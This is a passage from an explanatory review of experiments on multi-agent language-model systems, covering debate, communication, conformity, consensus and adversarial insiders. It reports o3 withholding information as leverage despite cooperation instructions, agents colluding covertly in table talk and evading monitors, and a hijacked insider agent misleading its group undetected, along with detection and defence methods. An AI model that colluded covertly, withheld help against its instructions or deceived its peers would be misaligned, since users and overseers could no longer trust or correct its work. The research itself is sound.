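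In the cooperative version, the two models agreed on an answer in at least 96% of cases, which left the judge almost nothing to decide. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. In effect, the models' discussion settled the question, even when they agreed on a wrong answer.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and they did no training. They say that a fundamentally dishonest model would be a problem for both protocols, but in different ways. In debate, the liar's opponent gains by exposing it, whereas a cooperative partner is supposed to consider changing its mind. One persuasive liar could therefore win its partner over and leave the judge with a unanimous wrong answer.

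The cooperative framing would probably not last if the models were trained to win. Kenton and colleagues tested something similar. They told some critics to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, but still rewarded them for defeating the generator. By the end of training, the reward had overridden these instructions, and the critics raised the same petty objections as critics told to attack. If each partner in disagreement resolution were rewarded when the judge accepted its first answer, neither would have a reason to concede, and the exchange would become a debate again.

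A shared reward for convincing the judge would avoid that conflict, but with a judge that accepts nearly every agreed answer, the easiest way to earn the reward would be to agree quickly, whether or not the answer was right. Rewarding only correct answers would solve this, but it requires an answer key, which would make the judge unnecessary. For harder questions, a designer could limit cooperation to models that are not under pressure to win, and reward a separate critic for finding errors in whatever they agree on.

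## Experiments on whether agents' messages are understood

Agents can fail to work together even when none has a reason to mislead the others. Each has to work out what its partners need to know and put it in words they can use. Researchers test this by giving several agents one goal and splitting the information needed to reach it among them.

### Three directors and a builder

In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026), language models build small structures from coloured blocks in a text-only simulator. Each structure stands on a three-by-three grid and is up to three layers high. Three agents, called directors, each see one side of the finished structure. A fourth agent, the builder, sees only the board and the directors' messages. Each turn, the directors give instructions, and the builder places one block, removes one, or asks for clarification. A game lasts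 20 turns, and many games start with part of the structure already in place.

The study opens with a theorem that an instruction is "fully actionable" only if it satisfies all four of Grice's maxims. Let *U* be the facts a message conveys, counting every way of reading it. Let *D* be the facts in the director's view, and *R* the part of *D* that is not yet on the board and that the director has not yet mentioned. A fully actionable message meets two conditions:

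1. Everything in *U* is also in *D*, and at least one fact in *U* is not yet true of the board.
2. |*U* ∩ *D*| / |*U* ∪ *R*| = 1, which means that the message covers everything the director still has to tell and adds nothing false.

Most of this follows from the definitions. The proof defines Quality as "everything in *U* is in *D*" and Relation as "something in *U* is not yet true of the board", so together they make up the first condition. It defines Quantity as containing all of *R* and nothing outside *D*, which is the second condition. Manner requires a message to have only one reading. The theorem is slightly too strong here, because an ambiguous message still passes if all its readings are true and together they cover *R*.

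The definition of Quantity is also odd for this game. A director facing an empty board sees nine block faces. If each face counts as one fact, a correct instruction about one of them scores only 1/9, even though the builder can place only one block per turn. To score 1, a director would have to describe its whole side, yet a message with two instructions counts as a breach of Manner in the experiments.

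The theorem is therefore weak evidence that agents need Grice's norms, but it suggests a testable prediction. A false or irrelevant instruction corresponds to no correct move, so moves based on it should often fail. An incomplete or ambiguous instruction should more often lead to a legal but wrong move, and a more capable builder should better work out what the director meant.

### What talking costs

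To see how hard the building itself is, VanderHoeven and colleagues let a lone builder see all three sides. It finished with 92–93% of the structure complete. When the directors and the builder could all see everything, but the builder had to work from the directors' instructions, the groups finished with 40–46% complete. About 30% was already in place at the start of an average game, so the lone builder added 62–64 percentage points and the groups only 10–16.

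The comparison probably overstates how much talking hurts performance. Each turn, the lone builder also received three legal moves from the finished structure. The group's builder had a tool that estimated how much each director's instruction would help, but that tool is less useful when all the instructions are bad. A cleaner test would give both builders the same aid.

When each director could again see only its own side, progress roughly halved. The experiment compared three prompts for the builder. One gave no advice on interpretation, one told it to take messages at face value, and one, based on Grice's maxims, told it to look for the most informative message and consider whether anything was misleading, off-topic or unclear. The table gives the average progress in percentage points over 40 games, with GPT-4.1-mini as the builder.

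| Builder's prompt | GPT-4.1-mini directors, with tool | Without tool | GPT-5.4-mini directors, with tool | Without tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5.8 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Face value | 6.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Gricean | 8.7 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 4.7 |

The Gricean prompt helped only with the older directors and the tool, and that gain was of borderline statistical significance. The tool usually helped more, but it scores moves against a finished structure that no agent in the game fully knows. A group solving a real problem would seldom have such a tool.

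The results by maxim partly support the prediction.

| Maxim | What counted as a breach | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | A judge model found the block, its size or its layer wrong | Accurate messages led to more correct moves, but the correlation was below 0.07 |
| Relation | The builder followed a director whose side was already complete | Moves succeeded 48% of the time instead of 73% with the GPT-4.1-mini builder, and 65% instead of 82% with GPT-5.4-mini |
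| Quantity | Longer messages, as a rough sign of padding | Almost no overall correlation with correctness |
| Manner | One message contained two instructions | Almost none |

VanderHoeven and colleagues rank breaches of Quality as the most harmful, followed by Relation, Quantity and Manner, but they rank by statistical significance, which depends on the number of messages as well as the size of the effect. Irrelevant instructions did large and clear damage. In the games that supplied training data, groups gained 28 points when they started from an empty board but lost five when they started with the first two layers correct, because they took apart correct work.

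The tests of Quantity and Manner are too crude to show that these maxims matter less. A short message can leave out a detail the builder needs, and a message with two instructions can still be clear.

*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026), an earlier study of the same game, compared 15 models as directors. A judge model rated the messages of the seven proprietary models as better reasoned and more informative than those of the eight open models, yet groups with proprietary directors made less progress (39% against 53% on a combined measure). Directors that made the most use of their own view asked for more removals, and three directors could each want a different block removed. However, the builder was an older model, GPT-4o-mini, with a list of up to five correct moves. It may have done well with vague directors by picking from the list, so the result is not good evidence that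 weaker models communicate better.

The format also gives the models few turns to clear up misunderstandings. Nath and colleagues describe people who took 23 short turns to settle a single action when doing the same task with real blocks. The models have 20 turns for the whole structure, and each request for clarification uses one.

### Answers or probabilities

*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) found similar problems in a simpler task. Two agents each get a copy of a maze with about half the squares hidden, and they have to agree on a route. Even two copies of the same model, which may reason alike, have to find out what the other can see. Of the 32 models tested, those that solved mazes well alone did worse when paired with an identical copy of themselves.

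One remedy is to change what agents send. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that exchange only their preferred answers with agents that exchange probabilities.

Suppose Alice and Bob have to answer a yes-or-no question. Alice's first clue makes "yes" 70% likely. Bob's clue changes that to 85% or 55%. Alice's second clue moves the probability further in the same direction, to 95% or 45%. If they exchange only answers, Bob says "yes" in both cases. Alice can't tell which clue he has, so she can't use her second one and stays with "yes". If Bob instead says "55%", she works out that the probability is 45% and switches to "no". In this game, agents that exchange only answers make the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

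The probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% chance are right about 70% of the time. Shi and colleagues found that language models solving mazes often did no better when they stated probabilities than when they just named a move. The models did consistently better once the researchers corrected those probabilities. But the correction has to be learned from cases with known answers, which agents facing a new kind of problem may not have.

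### Help that costs nothing

An agent can understand a request and still not answer it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this in a game where agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of one model each start with a different share of 100 pieces of information. Every agent always has two tasks, each needing four particular pieces, and a public directory lists who holds what. Agents can make as many requests as they like, and the sender of a piece keeps its own copy. The prompt tells all of them to cooperate and maximise the system's total revenue, although the game credits each task's revenue to the agent that completes it.

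The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. To find out why each model fell short, Yadav and colleagues had software make all the requests in one version of the game, so a low score suggested that the agents did not share. In another version, software answered all the requests, so a low score suggested that the agents asked or submitted badly. The table gives each score as a percentage of the simple program's score.

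| Model | Normal game | Software asks | Software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at asking for what it needed. Yadav and colleagues class o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini as models that withhold help. The evidence is strongest for o3. About 39% of its private reasoning notes contained language about withholding or leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The figure was 8% for GPT-5-mini and zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

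The case is weak for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in the normal game and used such language in only 0.1% of its notes. Its score fell when software made the requests, which may mean that it handled the number of requests poorly.

An agent can also have a reason to withhold. It loses nothing directly by sharing, but if it expects its partners to bargain, it might keep something back to trade. That would be sensible for a self-interested agent, and o3 seems to have done it even though it was instructed to put the group first. With ten copies of o3 all waiting for a trade, the group completed few tasks.

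The researchers tried three repairs:

- **Explicit rules.** The prompt spelled out the best policy. DeepSeek-R1 rose to 82% of the program's score and GPT-5-mini to 77%, but o3 reached only 31%.
- **A bonus for sharing.** Each piece truthfully shared earned the sender a tenth of the value of a task. This nearly tripled o3's output, though only to 49%.
- **Less visibility.** Agents could no longer see each other's revenue, public system messages or their own past notes. Most models improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer tasks.

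Explicit rules are the easiest of these to use without a supervisor. A bonus requires somebody to check that the information is true and reward the sender.

All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Yadav and colleagues found no link between general ability and cooperation, but eight models are too few to rule one out.

### Codes that people cannot read

Agents that understand each other may still leave a record that people can't follow. In an early and extreme example, *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of small neural networks with no knowledge of human language to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only its own values for the items. In some games the agents could exchange non-binding messages, made of symbols that had no meaning at the start.

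Self-interested agents each earned only the value of their own items, while prosocial agents each earned the combined value of both agents' items. A score of 1 means that every item went to the agent that valued it most. Self-interested agents scored 0.75 with the symbols and 0.77 without messages, so the channel did not help them. They mostly repeated a single symbol. Prosocial agents scored 0.99 with the symbols and 0.95 without messages, so the messages accounted for only a small part of their success.

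Cao and colleagues see this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge, citing Crawford and Sobel's theory in support. That theory rules out all useful cheap talk only when interests differ widely, so the self-interested agents may have failed to learn a code that would have helped them both. The agents also had no memory of earlier games, so they could not punish a partner for lying.

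The prosocial agents' symbols meant nothing to a human reader. In one game, the first agent sent 3 3 3 3 3 3, the second replied 6 6 6 4 7 4, and the first repeated its message. To test whether the messages carried information, the researchers trained another network to predict the agents' hidden values from them. It correctly predicted 81% of the second agent's values but only 26% of the first agent's, compared with 20% for guessing. The second agent had apparently learned to report its values while the first listened and worked out the division.

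This decoding shows that the messages contain the information, but it doesn't show what each symbol means. The meanings might also differ between pairs of agents. When Cao and colleagues trained one agent with several partners, the pairs used the symbols in largely unrelated ways.

Readable messages would have cost little in this game. Prosocial agents that could exchange only proposed divisions, which anyone can read, scored 0.93.

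### Shorthand among language models

Language models start from human language but may not keep to its ordinary use. Fortune (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The bots had no incentive to stick to English and drifted into lines such as "i i can i i i everything else", which meant that the speaker wanted three items and the other could have the rest. The bots had found a shorter way to make an offer, but newspapers misleadingly reported that Facebook had shut down robots with a secret language.

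More recent agents have developed something closer to slang. The company Emergence AI runs simulated societies of agents on a platform that Akkil, Kokku and colleagues built to study behaviour over weeks instead of minutes (*Emergence World*, 2026). According to Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026), the agents began inventing phrases within days without being told to. Agents based on DeepSeek's models used "forge-smith" for an agent that makes tools for others. An agent based on an Anthropic model wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands", apparently a document that three independent reviewers had checked. Agents based on Mistral's models wrote "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times, as a warning that past behaviour has consequences.

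The headline overstates the evidence. The words are English, and the researchers could explain several of the phrases from context. The examples were also picked for their strangeness, so they don't show how much of the conversation a person would fail to follow. Still, slang makes a long log harder to read, and a reader may take a familiar word in its usual sense without noticing that the agents mean something else.

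### Signs of collusion inside the models

Agents can also hide content in text that looks ordinary, so a person or program that reads only the messages may find nothing wrong.

Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (September 2026) describes an attempt to detect collusion from activations, the patterns of activity inside a model as it processes text. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones. They then combined the results across a group, for example by checking whether a few agents differed from the rest.

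One test was a game of blackjack in which two agents secretly shared information through table talk. The researchers had trained the probes on a very different kind of interaction. For each of four families of open models, the best detection method had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen colluding game as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, and guessing scores 0.5. A language model that read the same conversations could not reliably tell the two kinds of game apart. When the researchers directed Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it marked every game as collusion.

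Those scores are for the best method in each family, but someone monitoring a new system would have to choose a method before knowing which works best. The probes were also less reliable in the other test scenarios, which included committee votes and sabotaged code reviews.

The method also requires access to the models' activations. A company has this access for its own models, and so does anyone who runs an open model. But a shop whose sales agent deals with a customer's agent can usually see only the messages that the customer's agent sends.

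## Experiments on groups that decide by discussion

Agents that understand each other's messages still have to turn several opinions into one decision. In the peer debate protocol of Du and colleagues, agents first answer separately. They then read each other's answers and reasoning and all revise at the same time, repeating this for a set number of rounds. Many later versions add a final vote.

In one of the paper's examples, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The right total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. One agent first answered 225 and another answered 595. After reading the correct solution, the first agent corrected its number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It answered 595 a round later.

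In tests with three agents, debate scored 81.8% on arithmetic, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote among agents that never talked. On school mathematics the scores were 85% and 81%, a difference within the margin of error. Debate sometimes led the group to the right answer even when every agent started out wrong, which a vote on their initial answers could not have done. However, the debaters answered each question several times, while the agents that only voted answered it once.

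### How a correct minority loses

Suppose Alder adds a €1,500 delivery charge to the clinics' €8,000 order, for a total of €9,500. Birch is now cheaper at €9,000 with delivery included. Three agents compare the total costs. One notices the charge and names Birch, but the other two miss it and name Alder, so a vote at this point would pick Alder.

The agent that correctly chose Birch now reads two neat calculations that both favour Alder. Each of the others reads one calculation that supports its answer and one that doesn't. If the agents weighed the evidence, the delivery charge would decide the answer. But they might only count how many others disagree, with each agent switching its answer 60% of the time when both others disagree and 20% of the time when only one does. In that case, the majority favours Birch after one round only 17% of the time. In 38% of cases all three agents name Alder,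 so a manager who reads only the final answers sees no sign that anyone objected.

The same habit lets a lone wrong agent overturn a correct majority 17% of the time. If each agent is independently right on 70% of questions, two-to-one majorities are correct more than twice as often as they are wrong. Discussion therefore lowers the vote's accuracy from 78% to 74%, even though it raises the average agent's accuracy from 70% to 72%.

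Real agents also give way when they are outnumbered. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied how many of an agent's four peers gave the right answer. Agents were right 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

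### What discussion adds to a vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured the effects of voting and discussion separately. Groups of five identical agents answered questions from seven standard tests on subjects including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
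| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of discussion, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting produced the gain, and discussion reduced it. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best version of debate scored almost the same on school mathematics (94.3% and 94.0%).

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which agents count the answers they receive. For example, an agent's belief might be an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so the agent is 60% sure of the right answer. It adds a ball for each answer it receives from a peer. If the peer has a 60% chance of being right, the agent's belief in the right answer has a 60% chance of rising to 4/6 and a 40% chance of falling to 3/6, so on average it stays at 60%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Any single discussion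 may help or hurt, but on average discussion doesn't bring an agent closer to the truth.

This result depends on the agents ignoring how good each other's reasons are, which the agent in the treasure example did not do. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites it alongside a proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat a vote under other assumptions. According to *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents can avoid the martingale by stating their confidence and giving more weight to confident peers. This works only if the agents tend to be more confident when they are right.

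Groups that mix strong and weak models can do even worse. Wynn and colleagues combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into ten different groups of three and tested each on three sets of questions. Discussion lowered the vote's accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, although many of the changes were small. The largest drop was from 40% to 28%, for one Llama and two Mistral agents on academic questions. Agents still abandoned correct answers when told they would earn a payoff for being correct.

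Discussion hurt all ten groups on common-sense questions but helped six of them on school mathematics, possibly because agents can check a calculation more easily than a judgement about which answer sounds best. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Choi and colleagues' Qwen agents lost the most on simple arithmetic, where they scored 99% with a vote alone and 76% after two rounds of discussion.

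When discussion seems to help, the benefit may come from a second attempt at the question. To test this, Hao and colleagues asked some agents to reconsider their answers without seeing anyone else's. On questions where five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed, this alone changed 37% of individual answers. Over all 4,900 questions, a vote on the initial answers was right 76.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 77.35% whether the agents reconsidered alone or read each other's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion corrected 107 group answers, made 107 others wrong, and used 57% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

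### Why agreement is weak evidence

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven different models judged whether computer programs were correct. They were unanimous on 39.5% of the programs before discussion and on 95.2% after one round, but their accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. When an agent changed its verdict, it moved towards the majority it had seen about 96% of the time. Before discussion, two thirds of the group's wrong decisions had a dissenting vote, but after three rounds none did.

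When agents looked at the programs again without seeing any peers' verdicts, unanimity rose about 80% as much as it did with discussion. When they saw randomly generated verdicts presented as their peers' own, it rose 69% as much. The figures for discussion cover only the 291 of 600 programs for which every agent gave a readable verdict in every round, and the two comparisons use a matched set of 280. Agents disagreed more about the excluded programs.

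Shu recommends checking answers before the agents see each other's views, while disagreement still shows which ones may be wrong. Trying to restore a minority answer after the discussion is risky. Shu reports that in *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a model that read the whole discussion and could overrule the majority was right only 42.7% of the time when it did so.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a model of when a correct minority can win. An agent that disagrees with the majority either says so or withholds its view and repeats the majority's answer. Let *c* be the share of such occasions on which it withholds. Let *a* be the probability that an agent which withholds also adopts the majority's answer as its own. Finally, let γ be the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents to the right answer. A small correct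 minority grows only if corrections outpace these conversions:

(1 − *c*)γ > *ca*, or equivalently *c* < γ/(γ + *a*)

With γ = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the minority grows if agents withhold their views less than about 55% of the time. The formula assumes that agents who reconsider are more likely to end up right than wrong.

The researchers tested the model on tasks where a group could find the answer only by combining private clues. They treated an agent's answer to a separate, confidential question as its private view. As the model predicts, discussion helped less when agents withheld their private views more. Agents withheld more when told to value cohesion and less when told to answer honestly. But language models that reason before answering gained less from discussion than the same models with reasoning switched off. They often voiced dissent, yet they also adopted the majority's answer more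 readily in private. Each message could contain only a recommendation and at most one clue, so the agents had little chance to persuade each other by argument.

Newer models do not always yield to other agents in a discussion. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) put models including GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B into groups of two or three to discuss 50 political and social questions with no correct answer. Under friendly instructions, agents reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71–96% of replies, depending on the group. Under hostile instructions, they did so in only 10–19%. Yet in 92–97% of comparisons, an agent's final choice matched its first.

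Agents may defend opinions more firmly than factual answers, so these results do not show that newer models resist conformity in general. A manager can conclude from these results that a transcript's tone is not a reliable sign of whether agents agree or have changed their positions, since a group can sound friendly while its members still disagree, or argue fiercely without anyone being persuaded.

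### Collaborative debate

If the pressure to agree suppresses useful objections, different instructions might help. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* compared three versions of debate in which two agents looked for mistakes in GPT-4's answers. In the competitive version, each agent defended an assigned verdict before a judge. In the consensus-seeking version, the agents revised their answers towards agreement, as Du and colleagues' agents do. In the collaborative version, they looked for evidence the other had missed, conceded correct points and searched for weaknesses in their own claims, while software checked their quotations against the text. A judge using the same model as the first agent then made the final decision, so this version falls between peer debate and judged debate.

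The main measure was F2, a score out of 100 that penalises missed errors more heavily than false alarms. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Agents (the first model also judges) | Better agent alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
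| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1-70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaborative debate did best in every pair, but GPT-4o-mini paired with the weaker Mistral model still scored lower than GPT-4o-mini alone. The advantage over seeking consensus is also less certain than it appears in the table, because F2 favors agents that mark many answers as wrong. If 60% of the answers contained mistakes, an agent that marked every answer as wrong would score 88. The two methods were almost level on F1, a related score that weights precision and recall equally, in a single run with each of the first two pairs. In both pairs one method scored 76.3 and the other 76.1, and collaborative debate was ahead in only one of them.

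### A number that nobody cares about

Agents may fail to agree even when none of them benefits from any particular result. Berdoz and colleagues tested this in their number game. In each round, every agent proposes a number to all the others with a short justification, then reads the proposals and votes to stop or continue.

Without adversaries, ordinary programs could agree after one exchange by all adopting the lowest starting number. The language models had no such rule and had to find a number together. In 600 runs without Byzantine agents, they reached valid agreement 41.6% of the time.

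| Runs without Byzantine agents | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All runs with Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| All runs with Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that Byzantine agents might be present | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that every agent was honest | 75.4% |

Most failures were failures of liveness, with the groups running out of time.

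Berdoz and colleagues conclude that merely mentioning possible adversaries made agreement harder. This is plausible, because an agent that suspects its peers may hesitate to adopt their number or vote to stop. But in the prompt without this warning, the researchers stated that all the agents were honest and added "trust them!" Some of the 16-point difference may therefore come from this reassurance, and a neutral prompt would be needed to separate the two effects.

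The researchers then added between one and four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one made the success rate collapse, and again the groups mostly ran out of time. The rules made this outcome likely, because the Byzantine agents won if time ran out and their votes counted when the group decided whether to stop. With four Byzantine agents, a two-thirds majority required all eight honest agents to vote together. The experiment shows that a few agents can block a decision, but it provides little evidence on whether they could steer the group to a number they chose.

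A simple filter can also help when every agent is honest. In a similar game, Anand and Pappas had software remove the six highest and six lowest proposals before each agent chose its next number. Fifteen honest agents, all using the small model Llama 3.2-3B, agreed in six of ten runs without the filter and in all ten with it. Ten runs is a small sample, but the result suggests that outlying proposals can keep even honest agents from agreeing.

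### Do stronger models agree more easily?

Small open models are useful for finding ways a group can fail and for comparing conditions such as group size, but they can't show how often frontier models would fail. In Berdoz and colleagues' experiment, moving from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion-parameter one more than quadrupled the success rate. Nobody appears to have repeated their exact game with frontier models, but other studies have tested similar abilities.

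In *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had to agree on either 0 or 1, while each agent could write only to its neighbours in a network. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded 69% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 67%. Agreeing on one of two values is easier than agreeing on one of many numbers, and the agents had no reason to suspect each other.

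Factors other than model size also affect how often agents agree. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to resolve conflicts over goals without negotiating. Five of seven models, including the fairly small Phi-4 and Ministral 3, agreed on more than 90% of conflicts at the first attempt. Two Llama models agreed on only 71% and 61%.

*Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) provides the closest test of current models. In the first task, four agents estimated how many workers a business would need in each of three roles, and each agent held one private fact about the coming week. In the second, six agents also had to recognise that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. The agents exchanged messages for ten rounds. A run succeeded if, for every role, the group's median estimate was within one worker of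 the right answer and the agents' estimates were within one worker of each other.

| Model | First task, with explanations | First task, numbers only | Second task, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
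| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

In the first task, the agents generally needed explanations to combine their private facts. An agent could in principle have worked out a peer's fact from how far the peer's estimate differed from a shared starting figure, but the groups rarely managed this. The explanations also left a record that a person could read.

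The low scores on the second task do not mean that the GPT-5.6 groups usually got the answer wrong. Across all six models, the median was accurate in 68% of the runs with explanations, but the agents' estimates were close together in only 42%. Gao told the agents that the median would be the group's decision and never asked them to agree, so an agent had no need to change its estimate once the median was right.

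## Experiments with a hidden adversary in the discussion

Every agent in Gao's groups was trying to get the staffing right. Suppose instead that Alder has hijacked one of the four clinics' agents. That agent can't forge messages, block them, or change how the group counts votes. Like the other members, it can only state an answer and argue for it, but it argues for Alder even when Birch is cheaper. The other three agents don't know the group contains an adversary.

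### One insider among four

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, measured how much damage such an insider can do in a peer debate. The three honest agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model. The group discussed 400 hard multiple-choice questions for three rounds, and then each honest agent submitted a final answer. These answers were right 69% of the time without an attack and 25% of the time with the insider. The researchers did not count the insider's answer, so the insider could lower accuracy only by persuading the others.

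One honest agent had instructions to be "extremely suggestible", which made the insider's task easier but doesn't explain the whole fall. If this agent had answered every question wrongly while the other two stayed at 69%, the average would still have been 46%.

The group's accuracy depended heavily on the insider's skill. An ordinary model instructed to mislead the group lowered accuracy only to 61%, and the strongest attack from earlier research lowered it to 43%. A more skilled insider may therefore easily mislead a group that withstands an ordinary model with such instructions.

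The adversary was hard to detect from the transcript. Ju and colleagues had another copy of Qwen3.5-9B read each finished debate and name the adversary, if any. It identified the adversary in 13% of debates, and it accused an agent in 20.5% of the debates that had no adversary. A stronger monitor might do better, but only if it looked for signs that an adversary actually shows. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) tests a method that restarts a discussion when an agent seems unsure what to do next. This helped groups of honest but confused agents, but an adversary may not seem unsure.

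In a second test, the three honest agents had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 20 within ten rounds. They did so in 46% of games without an attack and in 14% with the insider. The insider had no vote, unlike the adversaries in Berdoz and colleagues' game, which could stall a group with their votes. Much of the damage took little skill, since a member that proposed random numbers cut agreement to 30%.

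Even after 50 rounds, groups with four to eight honest agents had not reached agreement in 62–66% of attacked games, compared with 36–48% of games without an attack. Limiting whom the insider could reach helped more than allowing more time. When five honest agents had the insider at the centre of their network and could write only to it, agreement fell from 24% to 2%. When a stubborn honest agent held the centre and the insider could write only to that agent, the group agreed 88% of the time, slightly more than without an attack. The stubborn agent served as a kind of informal supervisor, because its number hardly changed and the others could adopt it.

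The choice of model also made a large difference. The same insider cut agreement from 96% to 21% among agents based on Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 94% to 75% among agents based on Gemma-3-12B. Both groups usually agreed when every member was honest, so a test without an adversary would not have revealed which was more vulnerable.

### Filtering messages or retraining the agents

Ju and colleagues tried four defences in the debate. Three are filters, adapted from research on Byzantine agents, that hide some messages from each honest agent before it revises its answer. The fourth changes the agents themselves.

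| Defence | What each honest agent does | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy with the insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reads every message | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Trimming | Ignores the dissenting reply whose answer has the least support | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Self-anchored consensus | Ignores up to one reply that scores below its own | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Confidence filter | Ignores members that are less confident than itself | 67.9% | 32.3% |
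| Retraining | Reads every message, but has learned to resist the insider | 71.3% | 68.8% |

Trimming relies on the adversary's answer being the unpopular one, which fails when honest agents are mistaken. If two honest agents have missed Alder's delivery charge and the insider also argues for Alder, the one agent that correctly named Birch has the least support, and the filter hides its objection from the group.

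The confidence filter recovered even less, although the researchers measured confidence from the models' output probabilities so that agents could not just claim to be sure.

None of the filters did well in the number game either. Trimming raised agreement under attack from 14% to 23%, and the other two made no difference. Self-anchored consensus lowered agreement from 46% to 25% when nobody was attacking, probably because the agents had little basis for scoring a proposed number, which is neither right nor wrong.

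For the retraining, Ju and colleagues collected discussions that included the insider and had the honest model generate several replies at each point. They then trained the model to prefer replies with the same answer that the agent had given at that stage without an insider. The retrained agents also did better against the strongest earlier attack, which was not part of their training, with an accuracy of 68.1% compared with 42.8% before retraining. However, the researchers did not adapt the insider to the retrained agents, which a determined attacker would do.

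The training may also make agents ignore valid objections. It rewards an agent for keeping the answer it would otherwise have given, even if that answer was wrong. In the attacked discussions, the member that kept pressing a different answer was always wrong, so the agents may have learned to resist any persistent dissenter. They might then ignore a clinic's agent that points out the delivery charge.

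Accuracy without an attack rose slightly, so the training did not spoil ordinary discussion. But this is weak evidence about whether agents still accept dissent when it is correct. The honest agents were copies of one model with the same information, and Choi and colleagues found that such groups gain nothing on average from discussion. These agents could therefore ignore each other almost entirely without a visible loss of accuracy. A better test, which Ju and colleagues did not run, would give one agent a decisive fact that the others lack and count how often they accept it before and after the training.

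Voting before any discussion would limit the insider's influence to one vote, but agents that each hold a different part of the answer need to hear from each other first.

### Scoring each answer against one's own

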